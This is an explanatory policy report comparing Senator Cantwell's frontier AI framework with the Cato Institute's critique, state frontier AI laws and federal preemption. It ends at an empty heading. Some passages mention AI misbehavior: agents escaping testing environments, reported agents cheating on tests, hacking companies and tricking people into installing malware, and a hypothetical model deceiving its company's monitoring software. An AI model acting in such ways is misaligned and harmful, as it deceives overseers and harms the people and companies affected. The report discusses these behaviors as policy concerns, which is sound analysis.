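# The Cato Institute's Critique of Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework

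## Cantwell's framework and Cato's response

On October 7, 2026, Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington State, published a framework for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Cantwell is the ranking member (the senior minority-party member) and a former chair of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation, which oversees AI. Two days later, Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C., replied with a blog post, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026). Londoño's one condition for any federal AI framework is that it replace the states' separate AI laws.

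Cantwell and Cato both want Congress to legislate, but they differ over what the law should contain and what should happen to existing state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, in Cantwell's description, threatened states with lawsuits and funding cuts for protecting their residents from AI-powered fraud. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025), she objected to the order's "overly broad preemption" but also called for a bipartisan national framework. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, wrote in July that recent events had made it more urgent for Congress to establish a statutory regime.

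### Catastrophic risk, NIST and CAISI

The framework mainly targets catastrophic risk. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists what Cantwell says federal standards must address: AI-enabled cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; and automated improvement and autonomous agents that escape secure testing environments. Automated improvement means AI making itself or its successors more capable. An agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own, such as running code or using websites. Developers usually test new agents in a sealed computer system to contain their mistakes, and an agent escapes when it reaches systems outside.

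That list does not include fraud, scams and deepfakes, the harms Cantwell stressed in December 2025. It also leaves out harms to children and workers, which the framework handles under a separate principle. Cantwell uses the term "covered model" for a model that would be subject to the safety standards, which are for AI systems "that could cause catastrophic harm". A statute would have to turn that phrase into a test that companies can apply to their own models, perhaps a threshold of computing power or a measured capability. The choice of test would largely determine how many developers the law covers.

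The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, would write the standards. NIST publishes measurement methods and technical standards, and its guidelines for people who develop and deploy AI are voluntary, as a Washington Examiner opinion piece against a licensing system pointed out. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. According to the same piece, most frontier AI companies have voluntarily committed to let CAISI evaluate their models before launch, and the center is meant to give the government and the public early warning.

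Cantwell has worked on a milder version of this system before. In February 2026 she and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a statutory basis. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Young's office, describes a center that would promote voluntary standards and work with the national laboratories to create testbeds, which are facilities for trying out AI systems. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*.

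The October framework would make NIST's standards binding. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) presented this as an evolution of Cantwell's previous work, at a time when safety concerns in the industry had grown radically within months. "Evolution" understates the change, since the guidance she backed in February was something a company could ignore, while the standards she wanted by October would determine whether a company may release a model.

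### The six principles

In Cantwell's order, with the main content of each, the principles are these:

1. Clear, enforceable federal safety standards for developing and deploying frontier AI. NIST, in coordination with other agencies, would write measurable, risk-based standards, including specialized ones for open-source models, whose trained weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) anyone can download, run and modify.
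2. Continuous testing, reviewing and auditing. Government and independent experts would keep testing covered models, and a developer could not release one until an independent audit had confirmed that it meets the standards.
3. Transparency and accountability. Frontier developers would publicly disclose potential risks and their steps to reduce them, and would report safety incidents to the authorities or face consequences.
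4. Public-private partnerships. Government and industry would work together on "defensive AI" against AI-powered cyberattacks, and the federal government would help state and local governments protect critical infrastructure and essential services.
5. Protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of consequential AI. This principle takes in children's use of AI products, money for worker training, and the use of AI in "consequential decisions", a phrase that in AI legislation usually refers to matters such as hiring, lending and housing.
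6. US-led global cooperation. The United States would lead other countries in adopting and upholding common standards for AI safety and security.

Standards, testing and disclosure make up the regulatory core of the plan, which Cantwell summarizes as "clear safety standards, continuous testing, and reporting of serious failures". These parts depend on one another. NIST first has to define acceptable safety precisely enough to measure. Testers need those measures to know what to look for, and auditors need them to confirm anything. After release, testing continues and the developer reports what goes wrong, which gives NIST material for the regular updates Cantwell wants. The design is weakest at the first step, because if NIST is late or vague, auditors have nothing to audit against. A rule that forbids release without an audit then either blocks releases or becomes a formality.

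The burden would also vary by model. Cantwell asks for "proportionate" safeguards, with heightened review for systems that exhibit dangerous capabilities or can improve themselves in ways that may get around safety controls. Covered models with neither trait would presumably face lighter requirements, but NIST would decide how much lighter.

Cantwell has long leaned toward government testing of AI models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* reports that, at a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks, she said federal agencies must take the lead in testing frontier models, including the national laboratories and specialists in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security. Her framework gives outside experts a larger role alongside these agencies.

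The remaining principles are less closely connected and could be enacted separately. A worker-training fund or a diplomatic effort on common standards could go ahead without the audit rule, and vice versa. These principles affect political support for the package, since a senator who dislikes federal standards for frontier models might still vote for help with cyber defense or protections for children.

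### Legislative status

The framework contains no legislative text. A Democratic committee aide, speaking to Roll Call on condition of anonymity, said that it could develop into more than one bill and that the intention was to write bipartisan legislation. The aide left the enforcement mechanism to later negotiation. The framework therefore commits Cantwell to a direction, but its key terms ("proportionate", "risk-based" and "independent") are compatible with either a demanding statute or a mild one.

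Other senators were also working on AI policy at the time. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had said he was preparing an AI bill, and Cantwell had no part in those negotiations. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and a federal standard to address what he called a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft from Senate negotiators. The draft would place a duty of care on AI firms, which generally means a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

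Senators negotiating that draft were already discussing a version of the power to stop a release, the most forceful part of Cantwell's framework, three weeks before she published it. They had paired that power with an override of state law, which is not covered under any of Cantwell's six headings.

The election partly explains the framework's timing. The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026), a reprint from The Seattle Times, described a new push for action in a stalled Congress. Roll Call noted that the framework could shape Cantwell's approach if Democrats won the Senate and she returned as committee chair. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, from the law firm WilmerHale, reported that Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. The framework, which Cantwell wrote while in the minority, is therefore a fair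 guide to what the committee may take up next, although any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The White House's voluntary approach

The framework contrasts most sharply with the approach of the White House and some Republicans in Congress, who have favored voluntary standards and self-regulation. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order on frontier AI that set up a federal process for evaluating new models. The order describes the process as voluntary and says it does not create a system of licensing or pre-release vetting.

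Events that summer, as Londoño recounts them, gave reason to doubt the word "voluntary." Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved to expand access to two of its models, Fable and Mythos. The White House responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic concluded that it could not enforce such a rule and shut the models down. Weeks later, after private talks with the government, it restored Fable with tighter limits on its capabilities. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model after a reported request from the White House. The government had not published a standard for what made a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

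Reports emerged in August that the White House would keep its testing framework from the public. The Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) quotes analyst Londoño's objection that the public has no way to learn whether a model has serious problems if only the companies under evaluation know what the government is testing and nobody publishes the results. Londoño also asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim and got the government's approval would still be liable for the resulting damage.

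Cantwell's proposal should therefore be compared with the executive branch's existing practice of holding back models by informal means, rather than with the voluntary system that exists on paper. She proposes to put a formal check in statute, with standards that she says should be clear and transparent. Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, also set the framework against separate and uncoordinated efforts by the states, the technology companies and the White House.

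### Londoño's post

Londoño published the reply on October 9 on Cato at Liberty, the institute's blog. Its full title refers to the good, the bad and the uncertain in Cantwell's framework. In the summary, Londoño argues that a federal AI framework could benefit consumers and industry, but that to do so "it must be a unifying, preemptive statute", meaning one that displaces state law on the same subject. Londoño writes that experience with other digital technologies has shown a regulatory patchwork, in which differing state laws apply to the same product or company at once, to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

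No copy of the post turned up beyond its title and summary, so which provisions Londoño put in which category remains unknown.

Londoño's thesis makes approval of a federal AI framework conditional, though a reader might have expected a libertarian institute to reject one outright. A "statute" is an act of Congress, so an executive order like the one of June would not qualify. "Preemptive" means that the act must displace state rules. A federal law that only set a minimum and let each state add requirements would fail that test, however good its safety standards were. "Unifying" is harder to define, but it seems to conflict with the aide's remark about more than one bill. Several acts could form one coherent regime, but they could also give a company separate duties on testing, children and consequential decisions, each with its own regulator.

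The framework is at best incomplete by that standard. It is not yet a statute, and Cantwell's record suggests she opposes broad preemption of state law. In July 2025 she led the fight to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a Republican budget bill. But she criticized the December order's preemption as "overly broad", so she may accept a narrower kind.

The best evidence for the rest of Cato's position is what its analysts wrote about similar proposals in the same months. Cato presumes that people may use a general-purpose technology freely, subject to narrow rules for specific concerns, and it regards any national framework as Congress's job. Londoño applied that outlook to the events of 2026. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) argued on October 20 that the government's power over frontier AI companies also needs limits. After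 the election, Londoño (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that there was an opening for light-touch law, because the new majority would want heavy-handed rules but would probably face a veto.

In July Londoño complained that the industry had no clear, public standard for what makes a model safe or dangerous. Cantwell's framework would partly address this through a published NIST standard. Londoño also warned in that post that an agency with the power to decide when a model is safe enough for release would be open to capture by the companies it oversees and to political pressure. Cantwell's audit rule would also make release depend on someone's approval. Whether the warning applies to it depends largely on who the auditors are and who can overrule them.

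## The libertarian view of AI regulation

Cato's scholars had a test for AI laws well before Cantwell published her framework. Jennifer Huddleston, who works on technology policy there, set it out in late 2023, just after President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. In a post for the Cato Institute, Huddleston started from the 1990s, when American policymakers presumed that the internet would be free unless someone proved a need for regulation. Treating AI the same way would mean following four principles:

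1. Look at existing law first. Policymakers should find out which harms current rules already cover, which significant ones they miss, and which rules obstruct useful AI.
2. Prevent a patchwork. Federal law should displace state and local rules that would stop one product from operating nationwide, but leave the states their traditional roles.
3. Prefer education to regulation. People who understand AI and the media can judge misinformation and deepfakes for themselves.
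4. Restrain the government too. Agencies should adopt AI where it improves their services, with clear guardrails in areas such as law enforcement.

In June, Huddleston (2026) restated these principles with small changes in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* Huddleston now proposed education as an answer to job disruption as well as misinformation, and accepted that some specific problems, such as cybersecurity, may need their own rules. Cantwell's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks, so the principles do not automatically rule out regulating the kind of risk she addresses.

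In practice, the libertarian view places the burden of proof on anyone who wants a new rule. They must identify a significant harm and show that existing law does not cover it. Cantwell's standards address harms on a scale that AI has not yet caused, and much of the disagreement is over what could count as proof before such a harm occurs.

### Existing law

Huddleston starts from the idea that AI is a tool. Fraud statutes apply whether a swindler uses a chatbot or a telephone, and a lender who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law with or without an algorithm. Huddleston noted that some agencies, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had already taken this view. On this reasoning, a new statute aimed at AI would repeat duties that people already have and burden everyone who uses the technology lawfully. Huddleston therefore concludes that lawmakers should review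 existing law and legislate only where it has gaps.

The inventory should also identify rules to relax. Huddleston wrote that existing requirements in health care and finance can be impossible for a beneficial AI product to meet. One remedy is a regulatory sandbox, in which an agency suspends some of the usual rules so that a company can test a product under supervision.

Existing law works best where there is a human wrongdoer. Huddleston wrote that the malicious actor "in most cases" will not be the technology itself, and Cantwell's framework is partly about the remaining cases. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued in September by the lead sponsors of three such laws, refers to reports of some of these cases, in which AI agents schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies in the real world and tried to trick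 people into installing malicious software. Fraud law requires a person who intended to deceive. If an agent breaks into a company's computers while carrying out a task that its user meant to be harmless, a court can still consider whether the developer was negligent, but only after the break-in and with few precedents.

A related view is that regulators should look at the industries that use AI. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Howell (2026) argued in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in those industries is as important as managing the risks of frontier models. This argument favors doing both, so it gives little support for leaving frontier models unregulated.

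### What regulators can know

Anyone who writes detailed rules for a technology has to guess how people will use it. Huddleston compared claiming to know in 2026 where AI is headed with claiming to have known in 1996 where the internet was headed. Londoño made the same comparison in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, May 2026), writing that no lawmaker thirty years ago expected the internet to create so much commerce and so many small businesses. Strict rules at that time might have prevented them without anyone knowing what had been lost.

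Technology moves faster than law, which Huddleston calls the "pacing problem." Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law who writes for Cato, argued in *The AI Future* (2026) that typical regulation is inadequate because companies deploy, test and revise AI tools faster than any committee can follow. Frazier still saw a role for government, and proposed pilot programs with rigorous evaluation, mandatory reviews, and sunset provisions, which make a rule expire unless lawmakers renew it.

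The argument is much stronger against rules about uses than against tests of what a model can do. Nobody can list everything that people will do with a frontier model, but a tester can check whether it finds and exploits flaws in software. Londoño's own May article described models that do this quickly and cheaply enough to let an amateur launch a large cyberattack. If officials in 1996 could not foresee online marketplaces, officials in 2026 may not foresee the next accident an AI agent causes, which is as much a reason to test agents as to hold back on rules.

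Cato's scholars also want things that are hard to combine. Londoño asks for clear, public and predictable rules, while Frazier asks for rules that change as evidence comes in. Sunset dates and scheduled reviews help somewhat because companies then know when a rule may change, though not how it will change.

### The costs of rules and of delay

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they do not shrink with the size of the company. Suppose an audit costs $5 million per model. That is 0.025% of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $50 million. The large developer may dislike the rule and still gain from it, because the rule keeps rivals out. The large developer can also afford lobbyists to shape the next version.

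Cato's analysts watch for anything that protects incumbents in this way. In a comment on copyright, the Cato Institute warned that the largest labs already have a "data moat" and that startups will struggle while the law on AI training remains unsettled. Experience with federal model testing gives the worry some support. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the White House had met with leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, to clear up confusion over the regulation of frontier models, and that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy of the resulting rules. But their complaint was about access to the rules, which a published standard would address, and it is little evidence of how much compliance would cost.

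Legislators can also write rules that vary with a company's size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists separate definitions for a "frontier developer" and a "large frontier developer", which would allow a bill to put heavier duties on large developers. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit. But a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by modifying someone else's, and an exemption based on size would free it from the rules.

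Delaying a useful product does harm that is easy to overlook, because the people it would have helped usually never find out. The victims of a harmful product can be identified and may sue. Officials are blamed for approving bad products but rarely for holding up good ones, so they have a reason to be too slow. Huddleston cites Europe, where concerns about the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, kept companies from launching various AI products early on. Frazier told a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025 that Americans would miss the full benefits of increasingly capable tools if state laws stalled their development. Writers at other free-market institutes agree. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer, speaking for the R Street Institute, warned Congress that many states were importing heavy-handed European rules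 and might apply them at even greater cost.

The harm from a delay depends on what people can use in the meantime. If a review delays a new frontier model by two months, users still have the previous one and lose only the new model's improvements over it. That loss may be small for someone drafting letters but large for a hospital waiting for a better diagnostic system. Repeated delays could also add up if each model helps develop the next. None of these writers quantifies the loss for frontier models, so their argument shows that delay does some harm, but not that the harm exceeds the benefit of a review.

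### Limits on the government

Cato's scholars treat the government itself as a source of danger. An agency that can approve or block a model can also punish a company that its officials dislike. In July Londoño compared such an agency to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Londoño said could impose extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. AI models also produce text and images, so control over models brings some control over speech. Inserra (2024) raised this objection in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*. Londoño returned to it in October 2026, warning that the power to sanction AI companies without clear rules puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

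Still, this view supports some legislation. Londoño calls FDA-style approval undesirable for AI, yet considers the White House's informal evaluation process worse in some respects. An agency acting under a statute would have to give public reasons, listen to industry and scientific critics, and allow appeals. Londoño therefore asked Congress for parameters that apply only to significant risks and for constitutional checks on the regulators. Cantwell's emphasis on catastrophic harm partly meets the first request, but none of her six headings concerns constitutional checks.

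### The March framework and the June bill

In March 2026 the Trump administration published recommendations to Congress for a national AI framework. The Cato Institute reviewed them favorably, mainly because the White House proposed to divide authority between the federal government and the states and did not ask for an all-encompassing AI law. The reviewer compared AI governance to a cake with five layers (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications), each of which may need its own mix of federal and state rules.

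Several recommendations matched Huddleston's principles closely. The White House recognized no "AI exception" to existing law, and suggested helping police and prosecutors pursue AI-enabled scams under current laws. It favored regulatory sandboxes and wider access to federal data. Cato's reviewer also agreed that national security agencies need enough technical expertise to understand what frontier models can do. Cato thus accepts close government study of frontier models, and its dispute with Cantwell's plan is over what the government may then do to the companies.

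The review had three main complaints:

- The White House wanted AI services to check users' ages in a way that protects privacy, which Cato's reviewer suspected was a contradiction in terms.
- On copyright, it left the courts to decide whether training on protected works is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Cato wanted Congress to settle the matter in the developers' favor.
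- It asked Congress to stop federal agencies from coercing AI companies over content, while the administration was itself in a dispute with Anthropic and had used several agencies to influence private speech. The reviewer called this an apparent hypocrisy.

In its complaint about copyright, Cato wanted a new statute before the courts had ruled, because the statute would remove an obstacle for developers. A "light touch" approach therefore does not always mean waiting to legislate.

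Cato was much harder on the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a 291-page bill that appeared around the same time. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had joined Cantwell's bill on CAISI in February, drafted it. AlterNet's *'Make users numb'* quotes Frazier and Huddleston calling it "a kitchen sink of internet and AI regulation". Cato evidently objects to bills that cover too much, even federal ones from Republicans.

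The bill that Huddleston discussed on June 9 was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers much of the same ground as Cantwell's framework. In a primer on the draft, the Cato Institute listed transparency mandates, government capacity for AI research and safety, education and workforce programs, cybersecurity and international cooperation. According to Trahan's office, the draft also defines catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and "independent verification organizations", so it too includes a role for outside checks. The clearest difference is that the draft would preempt some state laws.

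Huddleston praised the draft, "regardless of its specifics", for showing that Congress had recognized the problem. Huddleston wrote that neither differing state laws nor a series of short-lived executive orders was the right approach, and that the Constitution gives the job to Congress. In the June post, Huddleston endorsed only Congress taking up the subject and left the details for later analysis of their effects on innovation and free expression.

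Supporters of stronger safety rules had nearly the opposite reaction. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the proposal the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. Obernolte followed it in July with a separate bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose full name includes the words "Independent Evaluation". A House Republican had therefore already put outside evaluation into a bill when Cantwell published her framework.

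### The Joint Commitment

At the end of September, the White House and major AI companies tried to get outside audits without a law. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a roundtable with President Trump. The four-point plan centers on independent audits and on internal controls, including ways for companies to monitor their models' capabilities.

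The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the voluntary commitments of September 29 are called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord appears to be the same agreement as the Joint Commitment, since the occasion, the companies and the main promises match.

Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation. It appeals to libertarians because the companies accept audits and no agency gains the power to license models. Londoño added that other questions in frontier AI governance remained unanswered. These probably include the questions Londoño (2026) raised in August about the government's own tests, in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework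 Threatens Trust and Innovation*: who the evaluators were, what criteria they used and how outsiders could verify their work. Londoño reasoned that an evaluation should give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. A private audit fails to do that if the company keeps the result to itself.

Other commentators thought the commitment was too weak. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat whose district is in Silicon Valley, complained that it had no penalties or timeline, and said that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had drafted it. He pointed out that airlines may not certify their own planes. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) was more favorable to self-regulation but concluded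 that it would need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Reuters later reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. This timeline puts the September accord into practice and addresses half of Khanna's complaint, but it does not include penalties. The companies will also choose their auditors before the minimum standards are due.

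### The case for acting before harm occurs

Cato's approach relies heavily on responding to harm after it occurs. Courts make wrongdoers pay, the prospect of paying makes companies careful, and lawmakers learn which new rules they need from harms that have occurred. This works fairly well for most products, but it is doubtful that it can work for catastrophic risk, because nobody can compensate the dead and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the company that caused it.

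The second problem distorts a company's decisions even if its managers are careful and perfectly informed. If a disaster would cause more harm than the company could pay for, the company's expected liability is smaller than the expected harm. In an invented example, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that causes $2 trillion in harm, and the company can pay at most $200 billion. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the expected liability is only $2 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removes the risk would save society $15 billion on net, but the company would lose $3 billion by taking it. Liability law does not correct this, because the shortfall comes from the limit on what the company can pay.

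A supporter of markets might accept insurance as a remedy. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, noted that the federal government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposed doing the same for the most severe AI risks. A price would give lawmakers something to weigh against the costs of regulation before anyone is hurt. The estimates would be rough, as they are for terrorism, and would depend on the sort of forecast that Frazier distrusts. However, if the risk is left unpriced, companies tend to treat it as zero.

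Competition makes voluntary restraint harder to sustain. A developer that spends three months on extra safety work may lose customers to one that does not, and each can reasonably say that stopping alone would achieve little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a statement by more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, who argued that no single company or country can slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not call for a pause.

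The heads of three leading developers have also asked for rules. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance, though they disagree about how much power Washington should have. A libertarian can reply that established companies often welcome rules their smaller rivals cannot afford, which is a fair reason to examine the executives' proposals closely. This argument is weaker against the employees, who asked for a coordinated pace and would gain little from a barrier to entry beyond any rise in the value of their shares.

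Cato gave its most direct answer during a wave of public alarm. In early September 2026, a post by Jacob Coxon about the dangers of AI drew more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) wrote that more senior people had made similar arguments several times since 2023, and that a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, on resigning from OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million views. By Fortune's account, the message now reached more people and the political climate had changed.

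Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, responded on September 14 that society has found better ways to deal with such concerns, which balance the risks and let technology progress "without shutting down innovation". Two weeks later, Cato's blog published *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, in which Rikki Schlott (2026) was suspicious of any issue that everyone suddenly becomes passionate about. Sudden popularity is a reason to check an argument, but it does not show that the argument is wrong, and Fortune's account suggests that this one was several years old.

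Huddleston's reply is effective against a call to stop AI development, but Cantwell's framework does not propose that, and the case for acting early does not depend on a forecast that AI will end the world. In the invented example above, where the chance of disaster was 1%, someone could be 99% sure that Huddleston is right about a particular danger and still want the precaution if the possible harm is large enough and the precaution works. Cato's arguments about ignorance, delay and political abuse are strongest as reasons to doubt that the precaution works. A small chance of disaster does not justify an audit that catches few dangerous models and delays many harmless ones.

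Cato's scholars recognize market failure as a reason for regulation, and the opposing case might fit under it. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, discussed an AI counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American brokers. Frazier wrote that new governance should address clear market failures, or cases in which a lack of regulatory certainty holds back important development. Economists consider it a market failure when a company does not bear the full cost of the harm it may cause. But Frazier refers to failures that affect AI adoption and research, so it is unclear whether a risk to bystanders would qualify.

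Londoño asks whether a developer stays liable after the government has approved a false safety claim, which is more relevant to the point about costs. If approval became a defense in court, careless companies would expect to pay less for a disaster, even though the rule is meant to prevent disasters. Congress could avoid this by stating in the law that passing an audit does not limit liability. That would keep the incentive Cato relies on, though it would not enable a company to pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

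## One national standard or many state laws

Cato wants lawmakers to check existing law before they write more, and most of the existing law on frontier AI comes from the states. Congress can displace it through preemption, because the Constitution makes a valid federal law supreme over a state law that conflicts with it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the question of who should govern AI, once an abstract concern, had moved to the center of practical policymaking. Congress has three main options:

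- A floor sets a national minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states make employers pay more.
- A ceiling forbids states to add anything. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which the Institute for Law & AI cites as a precedent, preempted state laws on airlines' rates, routes and services.
- A freeze stops states from enforcing their laws for a set period, whether or not Congress has written rules of its own. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have blocked almost all state regulation of AI for ten years.

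A bill can also combine these approaches. Hung (2026), in a Georgetown law journal, discusses conditional preemption with federal baselines. Similarly, workplace safety law already lets a state run its own program if that program is at least as effective as the federal one.

### Cantwell's silence

None of the six headings in Cantwell's framework mentions preemption, and Roll Call's account of the contents reports no position on it. That account mentions states only as governments that need federal help to protect critical infrastructure.

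American courts generally presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law in areas that states have traditionally governed, unless Congress says so clearly. If Cantwell turned her six principles into a bill that did not mention state law, most state AI laws would probably survive, except where a company could not obey both state and federal law. Her framework would then be roughly a minimum standard that states could exceed.

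Cantwell may not intend that. According to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026), she was the lead Democratic negotiator on AI both times Republicans tried to enact preemption in 2025. In March 2026 she told the newsletter that she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works", though she endorsed none of the provisions in the White House's proposal. If she expects Republicans to ask for preemption, she has a good reason not to offer it in advance, but she may also not have decided.

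### Cato's case for replacing state law

If three states have rules and Congress adds a minimum standard that leaves them in place, a developer has four sets of rules to follow, compared with one if the federal standard replaces them. A federal law without preemption could therefore leave the developer worse off than no federal law at all, which is the logic behind Londoño's condition.

The Cato Institute has counted more than 1,000 state bills on AI and more than 160 state laws. It argues that AI is almost always a matter of interstate commerce and so "an inherently federal issue". However, the count includes laws on the use of AI in hiring and laws that only commission a study. Few of the laws regulate the developers that Cantwell's framework is about.

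An article in Lawfare makes a more specific argument by comparing state AI laws to a California law on the treatment of pigs. Farmers around the country changed their practices because of that law, since California is such a large market, but in theory a farmer could raise only some pigs by California's rules. An AI developer cannot split up a training run in this way, so one state's rules on training in effect bind the whole country.

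This is a good argument against state rules on how to train a model. It is weaker against a rule that a developer must publish a safety plan or report an accident, since the developer can comply without changing the model. If every developer follows California's rule everywhere, the country has one standard rather than a patchwork, and the objection is that voters in other states had no say in it.

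### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's was the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three laws, as does *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

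All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computational operations. They put extra duties on "large" frontier developers, a category based on revenue; California's threshold is $500 million a year. They also define catastrophic risk similarly, as a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
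|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Published report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Optional; the developer says whether it used one | Optional; the developer says whether it used one | Mandatory for large developers |
| Ownership and business filings with the state | No | Large developers | Large developers |
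| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

The main document is the safety framework, in which a developer explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it reduces the danger, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and who in the company is responsible. The report that accompanies a new model is narrower and covers matters such as intended uses, restrictions and the results of risk assessments.

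### One incident under three laws

Suppose a large developer operates in all three states. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its engineers discover that a model used internally has been deceiving the company's monitoring software in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The state laws count such deception as a critical safety incident even if nobody has been hurt.

Reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and the report to California is due by the Tuesday of the third week. If the model's behavior also put lives at imminent risk, the California report would be due first, by 9 a.m. the next day.

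In practice the company would work to the shortest deadline, investigate once, and adapt one written account for three agencies. If, to use invented figures, the investigation took 300 hours of staff time and each filing took 20, reporting to three states would take 360 hours and a single national filing would take 320. The extra 40 hours would be a real but minor expense for a company of this size. The answer would change if the agencies asked different follow-up questions or if their lawyers disagreed about whether the event was reportable. A company that missed every deadline, and had violated the New York and Illinois laws before, could owe up to $7 million.

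Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three state laws also let developers meet certain duties by complying with a qualifying federal standard, to the extent that it is substantially equivalent. Congress could therefore reduce the duplication without preempting state law, which weakens Londoño's claim that only a preemptive statute would help. Some duplication would remain, because the option covers only some duties and New York could reasonably deny that a federal deadline of 15 days is equivalent to its own 72 hours.

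### How much a patchwork costs

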